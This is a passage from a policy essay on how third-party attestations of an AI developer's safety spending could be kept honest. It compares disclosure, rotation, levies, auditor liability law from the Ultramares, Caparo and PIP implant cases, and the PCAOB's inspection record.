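Staff may be reluctant to speak in any case. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in autumn 2026, and that two of them told reporters they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. An attestor of D's ratio would need to hear from the engineer who relabelled a job, and that engineer is unlikely to be on a list D has approved.

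### Comparing the remedies

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy and probably the weakest. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Disclosure would still help a regulator exclude conflicted auditors, but the regulator should not rely on readers to correct for the conflict.

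A bar on advisory work would remove an obvious reason to please D. A bar that was too broad could exclude most of the large accounting firms, which increasingly use and sell AI products. A narrower rule could bar an auditor from advising D on anything and from earning more than a small share of its income from services built on D's models. D could still choose the most lenient of the remaining firms.

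The Gujarat evidence suggests that rotation is a weak safeguard. Auditors there falsified 29 percent of readings despite a three-year limit and the threat of losing their certificates, because each factory could replace one compliant firm with another. Rotation might work better if someone other than D chose the successor. It would also be costly, since each new team would have to learn D's logs, and D might run out of qualified auditors after two or three changes.

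If a levy on developers funded the audits, D's payment would not depend on the auditor's conclusion. If each of six examinations cost $5 million and repeat checks added a fifth, the total would be $36 million a year. Developers that together spend $40 billion on research would pay 0.09 percent of it, and D's share would be $9 million. That is well under the $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to invest with Accenture in mind. However, if D could still choose its auditor, auditors would still compete to be chosen.

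Having a regulator assign the auditor deals with that problem directly. The FCA, for example, can appoint a skilled person for a British financial firm. English local government has a similar arrangement on a larger scale. Public Sector Audit Appointments, a body that councils collectively support, chooses auditors for nearly all of them and sets the fees. In 2020 a government-commissioned review by Tony Redmond found the fees at least 25 percent too low. Few firms wanted the work, and only about 1 percent of councils published their audited accounts for 2022–23 on time. The researchers in Gujarat avoided that problem by setting a fee that covered the work, and more auditors volunteered than they needed.

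With so few AI auditors, a regulator might have to pay well above the usual rate, or train people first. Its officials might also favour a lenient auditor if their government disliked the spending minimum. Publishing the list of eligible teams and the reasons for each exclusion, then choosing the auditor from it by lot, would make such favouritism harder.

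## What a wrong attestation would cost the auditor

Choosing D's auditor by lot would remove the auditor's reason to please D, but it would not give the auditor a reason to read every project file carefully. Having to pay damages for a wrong report might, if somebody could sue and collect. No court appears to have ruled on an attestation of AI safety spending. The closest rulings concern company accounts, breast implants and a dam.

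### The client and other readers

D has the clearest right to sue because it signed the contract. If the regulator fined D $50 million for falling below the minimum, D could argue that a competent auditor would have found the mistake in time for D to correct it. The auditor would reply that D's own engineers mislabelled the jobs. New York's highest court accepted a similar defence in 2010, in a case about the collapsed broker Refco, and held that a company whose managers commit fraud generally can't recover from an auditor who missed it. The contract may also cap damages, often at the auditor's fee. D is unlikely to complain at all if the error overstates its safety spending.

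A regulator, a lender or a customer might rely on D's figure without having any contract with the auditor. Judges have disagreed for a century about what a careless auditor owes such readers.

In 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven certified a balance sheet showing that Fred Stern & Company, a rubber importer, was worth about $1 million when it was insolvent. The firm supplied 32 signed copies for Stern to show others, and the lender Ultramares relied on one and lost its money. In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), Judge Cardozo wrote for New York's highest court that an auditor is liable to its client for carelessness but to outsiders only for fraud. EBSCO's *Ultramares Case Establishes Liability for Auditors* quotes his fear that a slip might otherwise expose auditors to "a liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Under this rule, a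 regulator misled by the 20 percent figure would have to prove something close to fraud, for example that the auditor never opened the project files it claimed to have read.

Cardozo had been more generous to a third party nine years earlier. A seller of beans hired a public weigher, who carelessly overstated the weight, and the buyer paid for beans it never received. Cardozo let the buyer recover from the weigher, who had known that the buyer would pay according to his figure. If a law required D to send its attestation to a regulator, the auditor would likewise know who would read it and how they would use it.

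Many state courts now follow section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American law by judges and scholars. It makes a careless auditor liable to a limited group of people whom the auditor means to guide, or knows the client means to guide, in a particular kind of transaction. If D's auditor knew that a bank would use the safety ratio to set the interest rate on a loan, the bank could sue the auditor over a careless attestation.

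California adopted much the same rule in a case about Osborne Computer, an early maker of portable computers. Investors had relied on audited accounts that showed a small profit for 1982, but the company had lost about $3 million that year. In *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co*, Lucas (1992) held that outsiders can't sue an auditor for ordinary negligence. They can sue for a careless misstatement only if they relied on it in a transaction that the auditor intended to influence. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so this version may matter most for D.

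In a later Californian case, *Arthur Andersen v. Superior Court (Quackenbush)* (1998), the state's insurance commissioner sued Andersen over its audits of a failed insurer. Insurers must file audited accounts with the commissioner, and the court let the claim go ahead. D's regulator could make the same argument, but it would usually have little to claim. The failed insurer had left losses to recover, whereas a regulator that received a false safety ratio would usually have lost no money.

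British judges reached a similar position by different reasoning. Caparo Industries bought shares in Fidelity, an electrical goods company, and then took it over, relying on accounts that showed a profit of £1.3 million when Fidelity had lost over £400,000. In *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords rejected Caparo's claim against the auditors. An auditor owes a duty to readers it knows about who use the report for a purpose it knows about, and E-Law Resources' *Caparo Industries plc v Dickman* explains that Fidelity's auditors did not know about Caparo or its plans.

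The table applies these rules to a careless but honest report on D.

| Who relied on the 20 percent | Ultramares | Section 552 and Bily | Caparo |
|---|---|---|---|
| D itself | Yes, under the contract | Yes, under the contract | Yes, under the contract |
| A regulator to which the law sends the report | No | Probably, if it lost money | Possibly, if it lost money |
| A bank that the auditor knew would lend on the strength of it | Only if the auditor had dealt with it | Yes | Probably |
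| A business that chose D's model after reading about the ratio | No | No | No |

### Investors and the prospectus

American securities law gives investors stronger rights. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers the registration statement for a share sale, such as the one Anthropic filed in October. If the document contains an important false statement, people who bought the shares can sue. An accountant, engineer or other expert who agreed to be named as certifying a passage is liable for that passage. Buyers don't have to prove that the expert was careless. To avoid liability, the expert has to prove that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement.

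Suppose D raises $20 billion and its prospectus names the firm that attested the 20 percent figure. The true figure, 14 percent, then comes out and the shares fall by 5 percent. Buyers could claim up to $1 billion, which is 250 times a $4 million fee, less any part of the fall with another cause.

D could avoid this by leaving the ratio out of the prospectus or by publishing it without naming the attestor. Investors would then have to rely on Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on securities fraud. The rule covers statements made anywhere, but investors must show that the auditor knew the statement was false or, in most courts, was reckless about it. An auditor would therefore probably not be liable for testing too few jobs.

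Overlapping work raises a further difficulty because classifying it is partly a matter of opinion. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the US Supreme Court held that an honest opinion is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. However, investors can sue if the speaker misleads them by omitting facts about the basis for the opinion. An attestor could defend an honest view that $0.6 billion of D's compute was safety work, but it might struggle to defend hiding a $200 million disagreement between its own two specialists.

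Investors would also have to show that a reasonable investor would have considered the ratio important. That is easiest if the law sets a minimum, because a false ratio would then conceal a possible fine or an order to move compute away from products. Without a minimum, D could say that its safety share had no effect on its profits, and some shareholders might have preferred it lower. Anthropic might find that harder to argue because, as a public benefit corporation, it tells investors that it must balance their financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against the responsible development of AI.

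In 2022 the SEC used these laws to accuse the Brazilian mining company Vale of misleading investors about the safety of its dams before one collapsed at Brumadinho in 2019, killing 270 people. Vale paid $55.9 million to settle. The families of the dead could not have brought that case, because securities law protects people who buy or sell securities. If D's neglected safety work led to a disaster, most of the victims could not sue under these laws either.

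### The PIP breast implants

Patients have had some success in suing a certifier. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel it was supposed to buy from the American company Nusil. EU law required an approved private inspector, known as a notified body, to assess PIP's quality system before PIP could sell the implants. PIP hired the German certification company TÜV Rheinland, which approved the system in 1997 and renewed its approval three times.

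Health inspectors discovered the wrong gel in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation the same month. Gen Re, a reinsurer, counts more than 400,000 potential claimants worldwide and suggests they turned to TÜV Rheinland partly because PIP had too little insurance. According to Neumann, in *Der Fall „TÜV Rheinland, Allianz*, PIP's policy covered only harm in French territory, and the EU's highest court allowed that limit in 2020.

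Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that the company would have uncovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records, but must take all the steps needed to meet its obligations once it has evidence that something may be wrong. The court left it to each country to decide whether patients could claim compensation, and Schmitt lost in Germany later that year.

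Other German claims remained possible. In a case brought by a health insurer that had paid for 26 women's operations, the Bundesgerichtshof (2020), Germany's highest civil court, found that patients had no rights under the certifier's contract. PIP had bought the certificate to get its product onto the market, and nobody could sensibly read the contract as a promise to patients. But the court also held that the law on high-risk medical devices exists partly to protect patients, so a certifier that carelessly broke it could owe them compensation, and it sent the case back to a lower court. A legislature that wanted the public to be able to sue D's attestor could state a similar purpose in a safety spending law.

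French law has no equivalent of the Ultramares rule, so anyone who proves a fault, a loss and a link between them can claim. In the PIP breast implant case, appeal judges in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, but another panel of the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) found it liable. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported that the second panel awarded €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women, or at least €39 million.

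The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, upheld the finding of fault on grounds relevant to any auditor of D. PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants that year. TÜV Rheinland's auditors admitted that they had checked the purchasing department, and PIP had not falsified the Nusil entries. The judges called the mismatch an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the industrial gel, because PIP's staff hid it only when they knew an audit was coming.

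TÜV Rheinland had argued that international standards required only periodic audits and samples, and that matching gel to implants was complicated because PIP bought many materials, made several products and held stocks. The judges rejected these arguments, but they quashed the part of the award that went back to April 2001, before the fraud had begun. They sent the remaining questions to Lyon.

An accountant could have spotted that mistake without a chemist's help, by comparing what the company bought with what it said it made. D's auditor could likewise compare the chip-hours charged to a safety team with the experiments the team completed. If a team had used $100 million of compute and produced no plans, results or models, a French judge would expect the auditor to ask why, even if the auditor's sampling method met every professional standard.

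Payment has been slow. EFE, the Spanish news agency, reported that in January 2026 a court in Toulon ordered final awards of €6,000 to €47,000 for each of 371 women, after earlier courts had granted only advances. That was almost 16 years after the inspectors found the gel, long enough that an auditor's partners could easily have retired, and the women's lawyer expected more rulings over the next two years.

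### The Brumadinho dam

A dam holding back mining waste at Vale's mine near Brumadinho collapsed four months after a Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD certified it as stable. TÜV SÜD is a German certification company unrelated to TÜV Rheinland.

Brazilian prosecutors allege that the subsidiary's engineers calculated a safety factor of 1.09 for the dam. The factor is the ratio of the structure's strength to the forces on it, and specialists recommended at least 1.3. According to the prosecutors, the engineers signed because they feared losing Vale's business, and another consultancy had lost its role after refusing to approve the dam. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. If the allegations are true, the engineers had the necessary expertise and understood the danger, but gave in to commercial pressure.

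The town of Brumadinho and one victim's family sued TÜV SÜD in a Munich civil court in 2019 over the dam burst there, according to Reuters' *Germany's TÜV Süd "shirking responsibility" over 2019 Brazil dam burst, court hears* (2021). *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026), published by the claimants' law firm, Pogust Goodhead, reports that more than 1,500 people are now claiming about €600 million, with close relatives of the dead each seeking around €680,000. The judges are applying Brazilian law. After three days of hearings in May 2026, they announced that they would take evidence from a technical expert and from TÜV SÜD employees. Further stages were due in the autumn, and no judgment on liability had been reported.

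Criminal cases are moving just as slowly. Brazil charged TÜV SÜD with environmental crimes in 2020 and five of its workers with homicide, according to Claims Journal's *TÜV SÜD Faces Group Claim In Germany Over 2019 Brazil Dam Collapse* (2021). Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse* reports that prosecutors in Munich expect to finish their investigation by early 2027.

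The claimants argue that without the certificate, Vale would have had to restrict the mine or evacuate people. Someone injured by D's model would have to prove a similar chain of events, and it would be much weaker. A person whose hospital lost power in an AI-assisted cyberattack would have to show that an accurate ratio would have led D to spend more on safety, that the extra research would have found the weakness, and that D would have fixed it in time. The implant patients could point to the gel in their bodies, but missing research may leave no physical evidence.

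### What each candidate could lose

A large accounting firm has the most money to pay a claim, because it has insurance, partners' own capital, and yearly fees that can run to billions of dollars. But its national partnerships are separate, so a claimant may be able to recover money only from the one that signed. The Munich claimants face a similar problem because they are suing the German parent over a certificate that its Brazilian subsidiary issued.

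A technical auditor may have few assets to lose. If it holds $5 million and loses a $100 million lawsuit, the claimants get $5 million and the auditor closes. The risk of a $100 million judgment therefore deters it no more than the risk of a $5 million one, unless its staff care about their reputations, as researchers usually do. Mandatory insurance would give victims more to collect. It would also give insurers a reason to check auditors' methods and charge careless auditors more, though policies ordinarily exclude deliberate fraud.

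Government officials risk the least. People can sue the US government over its employees' negligence, but not over misrepresentation, and in 1961 the Supreme Court applied that exception to a couple who had bought a house relying on a careless federal inspection. The law also protects decisions that involve policy judgement. In 1991 the court dismissed much of a shareholder's claim against officials who had helped to run a failing savings bank on that ground.

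The protection is weaker where officials skip a required step. In 1988 the Supreme Court let a family sue after a child caught polio from a vaccine, because the family alleged that officials had licensed it without legally required test data. If a statute required examiners to visit D without warning twice a year and they never went, somebody might have a claim. Nobody could sue them for deciding that preference training was safety work. Private technical reviewers would not have this protection, although some AI audit statutes offer other legal protections.

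### A $4 million client

Suppose a private auditor earns $4 million a year from D, and the contract caps its liability at one year's fee. The auditor knows that the ratio should be 14 percent, and D will hire someone else unless it signs off on 20. If the chance of discovery is 10 percent, the expected loss from signing is:

0.10 × $4 million = $0.4 million

Refusing costs the auditor $4 million a year in fees. If only a quarter of that is profit, refusing still costs $1 million a year, more than twice the expected loss from a wrong attestation. That expected loss assumes the auditor pays the full cap every time someone discovers the error, which is a high estimate given how long the implant patients waited.

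An auditor that cared only about money would refuse to sign a wrong attestation if the loss from being caught exceeded the gain from signing divided by the chance of being caught. The table gives this break-even loss in millions of dollars.

| Chance of discovery | Expected loss with the $4 million cap | Loss needed to outweigh one year's profit ($1 million) | Loss needed to outweigh one year's fee ($4 million) |
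|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 10 | 40 |
| 25% | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Raising the chance of discovery works as well as raising the penalty. If a second team regularly re-read some of D's projects and the chance rose to 50 percent, the expected loss would exceed a year's profit even under the low cap. But if the cap equaled one year's fee, the expected loss could never exceed that fee, however much checking was done.

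The cap also discourages honest auditors from doing extra work. Suppose another $1 million of testing would cut the chance of missing a serious error from 20 to 5 percent. The auditor would reduce its expected liability by 0.15 × 0.10 × $4 million, or $60,000. Liability would have to reach about $67 million before the testing paid for itself.

Damage to the auditor's reputation can change the result. If a scandal would cost a large firm clients worth $100 million a year, a 10 percent chance of discovery adds $10 million a year to the expected loss, which is more than D's fee. Arthur Andersen lost nearly all its clients after Enron. A specialist whose only other clients were five developers paying $4 million a year each would have $20 million a year at risk, so the same chance of discovery would add only $2 million a year to its expected loss. And if every developer wanted a lenient auditor,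 a reputation for leniency might even bring the specialist work.

### If the penalties are too heavy

In the Bily case, Lucas argued for protecting auditors because the client controls the accounts, the auditor sees only part of the business, and a loss can be far out of proportion to the auditor's mistake. He doubted that wider liability would improve audits much and expected it to make them more expensive and harder to get. According to Alexi's *What is the effect of a liability-imposing rule of liability for auditors*, Lucas's opinion also quotes the opposite view, that auditors would work more thoroughly and businesses would bear much of the extra cost. D could certainly afford a much higher fee, which would still be tiny beside its research budget.

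Scarcity is a more serious worry. In July 2010 Congress removed an exemption that had protected credit rating agencies from Section 11, and the main agencies immediately refused to let companies name them in registration statements. SEC rules required ratings in some offerings of securities backed by loans, so those offerings could not go ahead. Within days the SEC's staff promised not to enforce the requirement, and they later extended the promise indefinitely. The agencies won because nobody else could do their job. Perhaps five teams could examine D, so a safety spending law would be open to the same pressure.

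TÜV SÜD no longer offers dam safety inspections, according to Claims Journal. Its departure may have been good for dam safety if its work was as poor as the claimants say, but a field with few competent inspectors can't lose many without running short.

The SEC's 2024 climate disclosure rules would have protected outside reviewers of greenhouse-gas figures from expert liability under Section 11 if they gave only limited assurance. The rules never took effect, because opponents challenged them in court and the SEC later stopped defending them.

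Auditors can also limit their liability through the wording and scope of their reports. In 2002 a Scottish judge allowed a bank to pursue a company's auditors, partly because the auditors had known that the bank relied on the accounts and had not disclaimed responsibility. British accountants responded by adding a standard paragraph to their reports, disclaiming responsibility to anyone except the company and its shareholders. D's attestor could do the same, or it could offer agreed-upon procedures and state only how many job labels matched a project plan. The public could not sue over either report, and the second would not show whether D had met the minimum.

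Studies of company audits give mixed evidence on whether liability makes auditors do better work. Marshall Geiger and K. Raghunandan studied American companies that went bankrupt and found that auditors were less likely to have warned of the danger after a 1995 law made it harder for investors to sue. Divya Anantharaman, Jeffrey Pittman and Nader Wans found that auditors gave such warnings to struggling clients more often in US states where the law exposed them to greater liability. More warnings are not necessarily more accurate, since auditors who fear lawsuits may also warn about healthy companies. Clive Lennox and Bing Li studied British audit firms that had changed their legal form to protect partners' personal assets and found no clear fall in audit quality. But those firms could still lose money and clients, so the protection was much narrower than capping a firm's total liability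 at one year's fee.

In 2006 American bank regulators told banks not to sign audit contracts that limited the auditor's liability. Germany, by contrast, has long capped auditors' liability by statute. It raised the cap for listed companies from €4 million to €16 million, and removed it for gross negligence, after the payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 with €1.9 billion missing from accounts that its auditor had approved.

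A safety spending law could cap liability for honest mistakes and leave it unlimited for knowing or reckless ones. If a wrong attestation had a 10 percent chance of discovery, a cap of ten times D's fee, or $40 million, would make the auditor's expected penalty equal to a year's income from D. A small technical auditor could pay a $40 million claim only with insurance or a guarantee from a larger partner. Because hardly anyone could prove a loss from missing safety research, the law would also need to let the regulator impose the penalty without a victim's lawsuit.

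## What the PCAOB's record since Sarbanes-Oxley shows

A regulator can penalise a careless auditor only if someone notices the carelessness. Since 2003, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has had that job for auditors of American public companies. Congress created it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting profession's own checks had failed. Its inspectors review auditors' files from finished audits and publish part of what they find.

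### Peer review and the fall of Andersen

From the late 1970s the AICPA ran a programme in which accounting firms with public clients reviewed one another's quality procedures every three years. The largest firms mostly reviewed each other, and none of them ever failed a review. The AICPA funded the Public Oversight Board, the small body that oversaw the programme. In 2000 the SEC wanted the board to check whether the firms were obeying the rules on independence from clients, and the AICPA's section for those firms refused to pay for the work.

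Enron had used partnerships run by its finance chief to hide debts and report profits it had not earned. In November 2001 it cut its reported profits since 1997 by almost $600 million, and on 2 December it filed for bankruptcy. Within weeks Deloitte finished its peer review of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, and gave the firm a clean report.

Some people at Andersen understood what Enron was doing. Carl Bass, a partner in the group that advised Andersen's auditors on difficult accounting, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and in 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters. D's accountant could likewise remove a specialist who refused to count the $0.6 billion of overlapping work as safety spending.

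Andersen staff shredded Enron documents as the SEC began to ask questions. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and that August it gave up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing remained of the firm, which had employed 85,000 people. Another Andersen client, the telephone company WorldCom, had meanwhile admitted recording $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as long-term investments, a relabelling much like booking a product training run as safety research. WorldCom's internal auditors found it after Andersen had missed it.

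### What Congress changed

Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley almost unanimously in July 2002. The act requires an accounting firm, even one based abroad, to register with the PCAOB before it can audit an American public company. The board writes the auditing standards and inspects the firms. It can fine firms and individuals or bar them from these audits. The SEC appoints the board's members and must approve its standards and budget, as Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB unveils draft strategic plan for 2026-2030, seeks public feedback* explains.

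Public companies provide most of the board's money through a levy proportional to their market value, so accounting firms can't cut off its funds as the AICPA once did to the old oversight body. Brokers have also paid since 2010, when Congress extended the board's oversight to their auditors.

Other parts of the Act deal with the auditor's ties to the client. A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers whose figures are being checked, hires and pays the auditor. The Act bars the auditor from also keeping the client's books, designing its financial systems, valuing its assets or running its internal audit, though the auditor may give tax advice if the committee approves. The partner in charge must hand over to another partner after five years, but the firm can stay indefinitely. If a member of the audit team takes one of the client's top finance jobs, the firm generally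 can't audit that client for the following year.

Congress also required managers to assess their company's internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent or catch errors in its accounts. At larger companies, the auditor must give an opinion on those controls too. For D, the equivalent would be an opinion on how it labels compute jobs, in addition to one on the 20 percent. This would help because a labelling procedure that anyone can override may produce a correct ratio one year and a false one the next.

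### Inside an inspection

Each year the board inspects the firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and it inspects the rest at least once every three years. In 2024, 14 firms qualified for annual inspection, six of them members of global networks. Firms have no say in which of their audits are inspected. According to PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), staff choose some audits because they look risky and others by different methods, including at random. In 2024 they favoured, for example, audits of regional banks and of technology companies whose revenue was hard to account for.

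Inspectors check a few areas of an audit where mistakes are likely, such as revenue, rather than redoing the whole audit. They read the auditors' working papers and interview the team. If they still suspect a deficiency after discussing it, they describe it in a comment form, and the firm replies in writing. Staff then decide whether the matter belongs in the firm's inspection report. The firm has 30 days to contest a draft report before the board issues the final version, and can then ask the SEC to review a finding before publication.

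Part I.A of a PCAOB inspection report lists audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. Part I.B covers other breaches of the board's rules, and Part I.C covers possible breaches of the independence rules. The report doesn't name the companies whose audits the inspectors reviewed.

A Part I.A deficiency doesn't necessarily mean that the accounts were wrong. The firm often does more work afterward, which may confirm its original opinion or lead the company to correct its figures. The same standard would suit D's attestor fairly well. A firm that signed off on 20 percent without opening the project files for preference training would have a deficiency even if the figure was right.

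The board puts criticisms of the firm's overall quality control in a confidential part of the report and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problem to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. On 1 September 2026, for instance, it released further portions of two earlier reports for this reason (PCAOB, 2026). A regulator of safety attestations could do the same. If an auditor's reviewers agreed too rarely on which projects counted as safety work, the regulator could give the auditor a year to train them and publish the criticism only if the problem remained.

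### Why did deficiencies fall so fast?

The table shows the percentage of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency. The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, whose clients make up about 80 percent of the market value of listed American companies.

| Inspection year | All inspected firms | Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 34 | 16 |
| 2022 | 40 | 26 |
| 2023 | 46 | 26 |
| 2024 | 38 | 20 |
| 2025 | 23 | 8 |

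The Big Four's rate had been only 12 percent in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. The figures for 2025 come from *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) and cover parts of 780 audits by 143 firms. Rates varied widely between firms, and foreign firms outside the global networks had a rate of 58 percent. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook, 2026) reports rates of 34 percent for BDO and 33 percent for Grant Thornton, the two largest firms in the United States after the Big Four.

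When the rate first fell, in 2024, the board's staff attributed the drop to larger firms working more in person after the pandemic, training junior staff better and supervising more closely. They offered no similar explanation when the Big Four's reports for 2025 came out in August 2026. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the board for 12 years, argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) that the improvement is implausibly large. He calculates that the Big Four's rate would have been about 17 percent if the trend since 2022 had continued, and he puts the odds of a fall to 8 percent by chance at 1 in 14,000.

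Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC may have removed findings the staff wanted to include. The previous year's reports on the Big Four all had the same date. This time the board dated Deloitte's and KPMG's reports 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July, which could mean that some firms were disputing their findings. EY's rate fell furthest, from 28 to 5 percent, and both the board's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, and the SEC's chief accountant used to work at EY. Kramer admits he is speculating about a secret process, and he has found no evidence that either man took part in a decision about EY.

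Several facts point the other way. Bloomberg Tax's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025) reported in September, five months before Logothetis took office, that early data showed fewer flaws at the largest firms. George Botic, then acting chair, credited the firms' efforts over several years. Deloitte's report had the earliest date, yet the firm's rate also fell, from 14 to 5 percent. EY attributes the change to a "transformation" of its audit practice, according to Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms*.

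Inspection results from other countries don't settle the matter. The board's Canadian counterpart, CPAB (2026), found significant problems in 34 percent of the files it inspected in 2023, 24 percent in 2024 and 23 percent in 2025. Canada's rate therefore fell most in 2024, a year before the American rate did, and barely changed in 2025. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that, in a survey of regulators from 52 jurisdictions, audits with at least one finding had become more common since 2022.

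The choice of audits may also have changed. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB inspection reports*, which gives the profession's view, says that results may not be comparable from year to year because inspectors concentrate on selected audits and risks. The profession usually makes this point about bad results, but it applies equally to good ones. If inspectors picked easier audits in 2025, the deficiency rate would fall without any auditor doing better work.

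A regulator could avoid this problem by choosing part of each year's sample purely at random and publishing that part's results separately. It could also publish how many draft findings it dropped and why. Sarbanes-Oxley makes most of the PCAOB's process confidential, so the board might not be free to answer Kramer even if it had a good answer. He suggests that companies' audit committees ask their auditors what changed between the draft and final reports, and that Congress use its own powers to find out.

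### Have inspections improved audits?

Comparing audits before and after 2002 doesn't isolate the effect of PCAOB inspections, because Congress made many other changes at the same time. Researchers have instead studied auditors whom the PCAOB inspected at different times or could not inspect.

Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't. Foreign companies listed in the United States must use a registered auditor, but some governments, including China's and for several years those of some European countries, refused to let PCAOB inspectors in. Lamoreaux found that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in internal controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't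 perfect. But when China admitted inspectors in 2022, after Congress threatened to expel Chinese companies from American exchanges, they found Part I.A deficiencies in seven of the first eight audits they reviewed in mainland China and Hong Kong.

Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) studied whether PCAOB inspections of auditors made investors trust companies' reported profits more. Inspections began to affect companies at different times, depending on who audited them and when their financial years ended, so the researchers could compare companies already affected with those not yet affected. After inspections began, share prices reacted more strongly when profits differed from forecasts, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Trading around the publication of annual reports also increased.

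Some of the effect came from firms leaving the market. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) counted more than 600 small auditors that stopped auditing public companies after the Act, and these had worse records than those that stayed. The auditors that replaced them were more likely to warn that a client might fail, which suggests that the replacements were stricter. In later work on internal controls, DeFond and Lennox found that auditors whom inspectors had criticised became more willing to report that a client's controls were inadequate.

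Other researchers found smaller effects or none:

- Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman (2010) found that companies had paid attention to the old peer reviews when choosing an auditor, but that PCAOB reports made no detectable difference to firms' market shares. The peer reviewers gave an overall verdict, whereas the board keeps its criticisms of quality control secret.
- Jeff Boone, Inder Khurana and K. K. Raman (2015) studied Deloitte after the board censured it in 2007. Deloitte lost clients and its fees grew more slowly, but the quality of its audits did not measurably improve over the next three years.
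- Daniel Aobdia (2018), who had access to the board's confidential data, found that auditors worked harder after a bad inspection, including on other clients of the same office. After a clean inspection, their effort tended to fall.
- Peter Iliev (2010) compared small companies just above and just below the size at which the internal control rules applied. The rules roughly doubled audit fees and, on balance, reduced the companies' market value, although reported earnings became more cautious.

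Lennox and Pittman's result may depend on the setting. Aobdia and Shroff (2017) found that foreign auditors gained 4 to 6 percent in market share after the board published inspection reports on them. Inspection by an American regulator perhaps meant more in countries where the local regulator was weak. On the whole, the research suggests that auditors behave differently when someone may read their files, but it is less clear that public criticism improves their work.

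Audit researchers judge audit quality by signs such as bankruptcies that auditors failed to predict, corrected accounts and share price movements. None of these would show whether D's 20 percent figure was true. An overseer of safety attestations would have to create its own evidence through repeat checks like those in Gujarat.

### Leaked lists and slow discipline

Inspections work partly because auditors don't know which files the inspectors will open. In 2015 KPMG, whose inspection results had been worse than those of its main rivals, hired Brian Sweet, who had helped to inspect it for the PCAOB. He brought a confidential list of KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect. Over the next two years Cynthia Holder, another former inspector who had joined KPMG, passed on new lists from Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the board and hoped for a job at the firm.

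Senior KPMG partners used the lists to review certain audits again while their teams could still add to the files. The scheme ended in early 2017, after someone at KPMG reported it and the firm told the regulators. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC $50 million to settle charges over the leak and cheating by its staff on internal training tests. Courts convicted some of those involved but threw out the convictions in 2023, after an appeals court ruled in another case that this kind of confidential government information isn't property that can be stolen by fraud.

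The risk would be greater with AI because so few people can judge the research. An examiner who hoped to join D's auditor could tell it which projects a second team would re-read. The leak would be useless if the projects were drawn by lot only after the auditor had handed over its finished file.

The board has also been slow to punish bad audits. It fined Deloitte $1 million in 2007 for an audit of 2003 accounts. In 2019 the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, found that the board's inspection reports had identified 808 seriously defective Big Four audits since the board began work, but that it had brought only 18 disciplinary cases against those firms or their American staff. A case can stay secret for years. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* explains that the law keeps proceedings confidential until a settlement or final decision, so an auditor can keep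 signing reports for clients who don't know about the charges.

The case of BF Borgers, a small Colorado firm, shows that frequent inspections don't always stop even crude misconduct. According to the PCAOB's own list, it inspected the firm in 2023 as one of its annual cases. In May 2024 the SEC barred the firm from public company work and fined it $12 million and its owner $2 million. According to the SEC, the firm had copied old working papers, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never took place, and more than 1,500 filings had incorporated its work.

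### A board under pressure

Companies and conservative groups have long complained about the board's cost and its independence from elected officials. In 2010, the Supreme Court ruled on an early lawsuit, letting the board survive but requiring that the SEC be able to dismiss its members without showing misconduct. SEC chairs from both parties have used that power, replacing the whole board after the KPMG leak and removing its chair in 2021.

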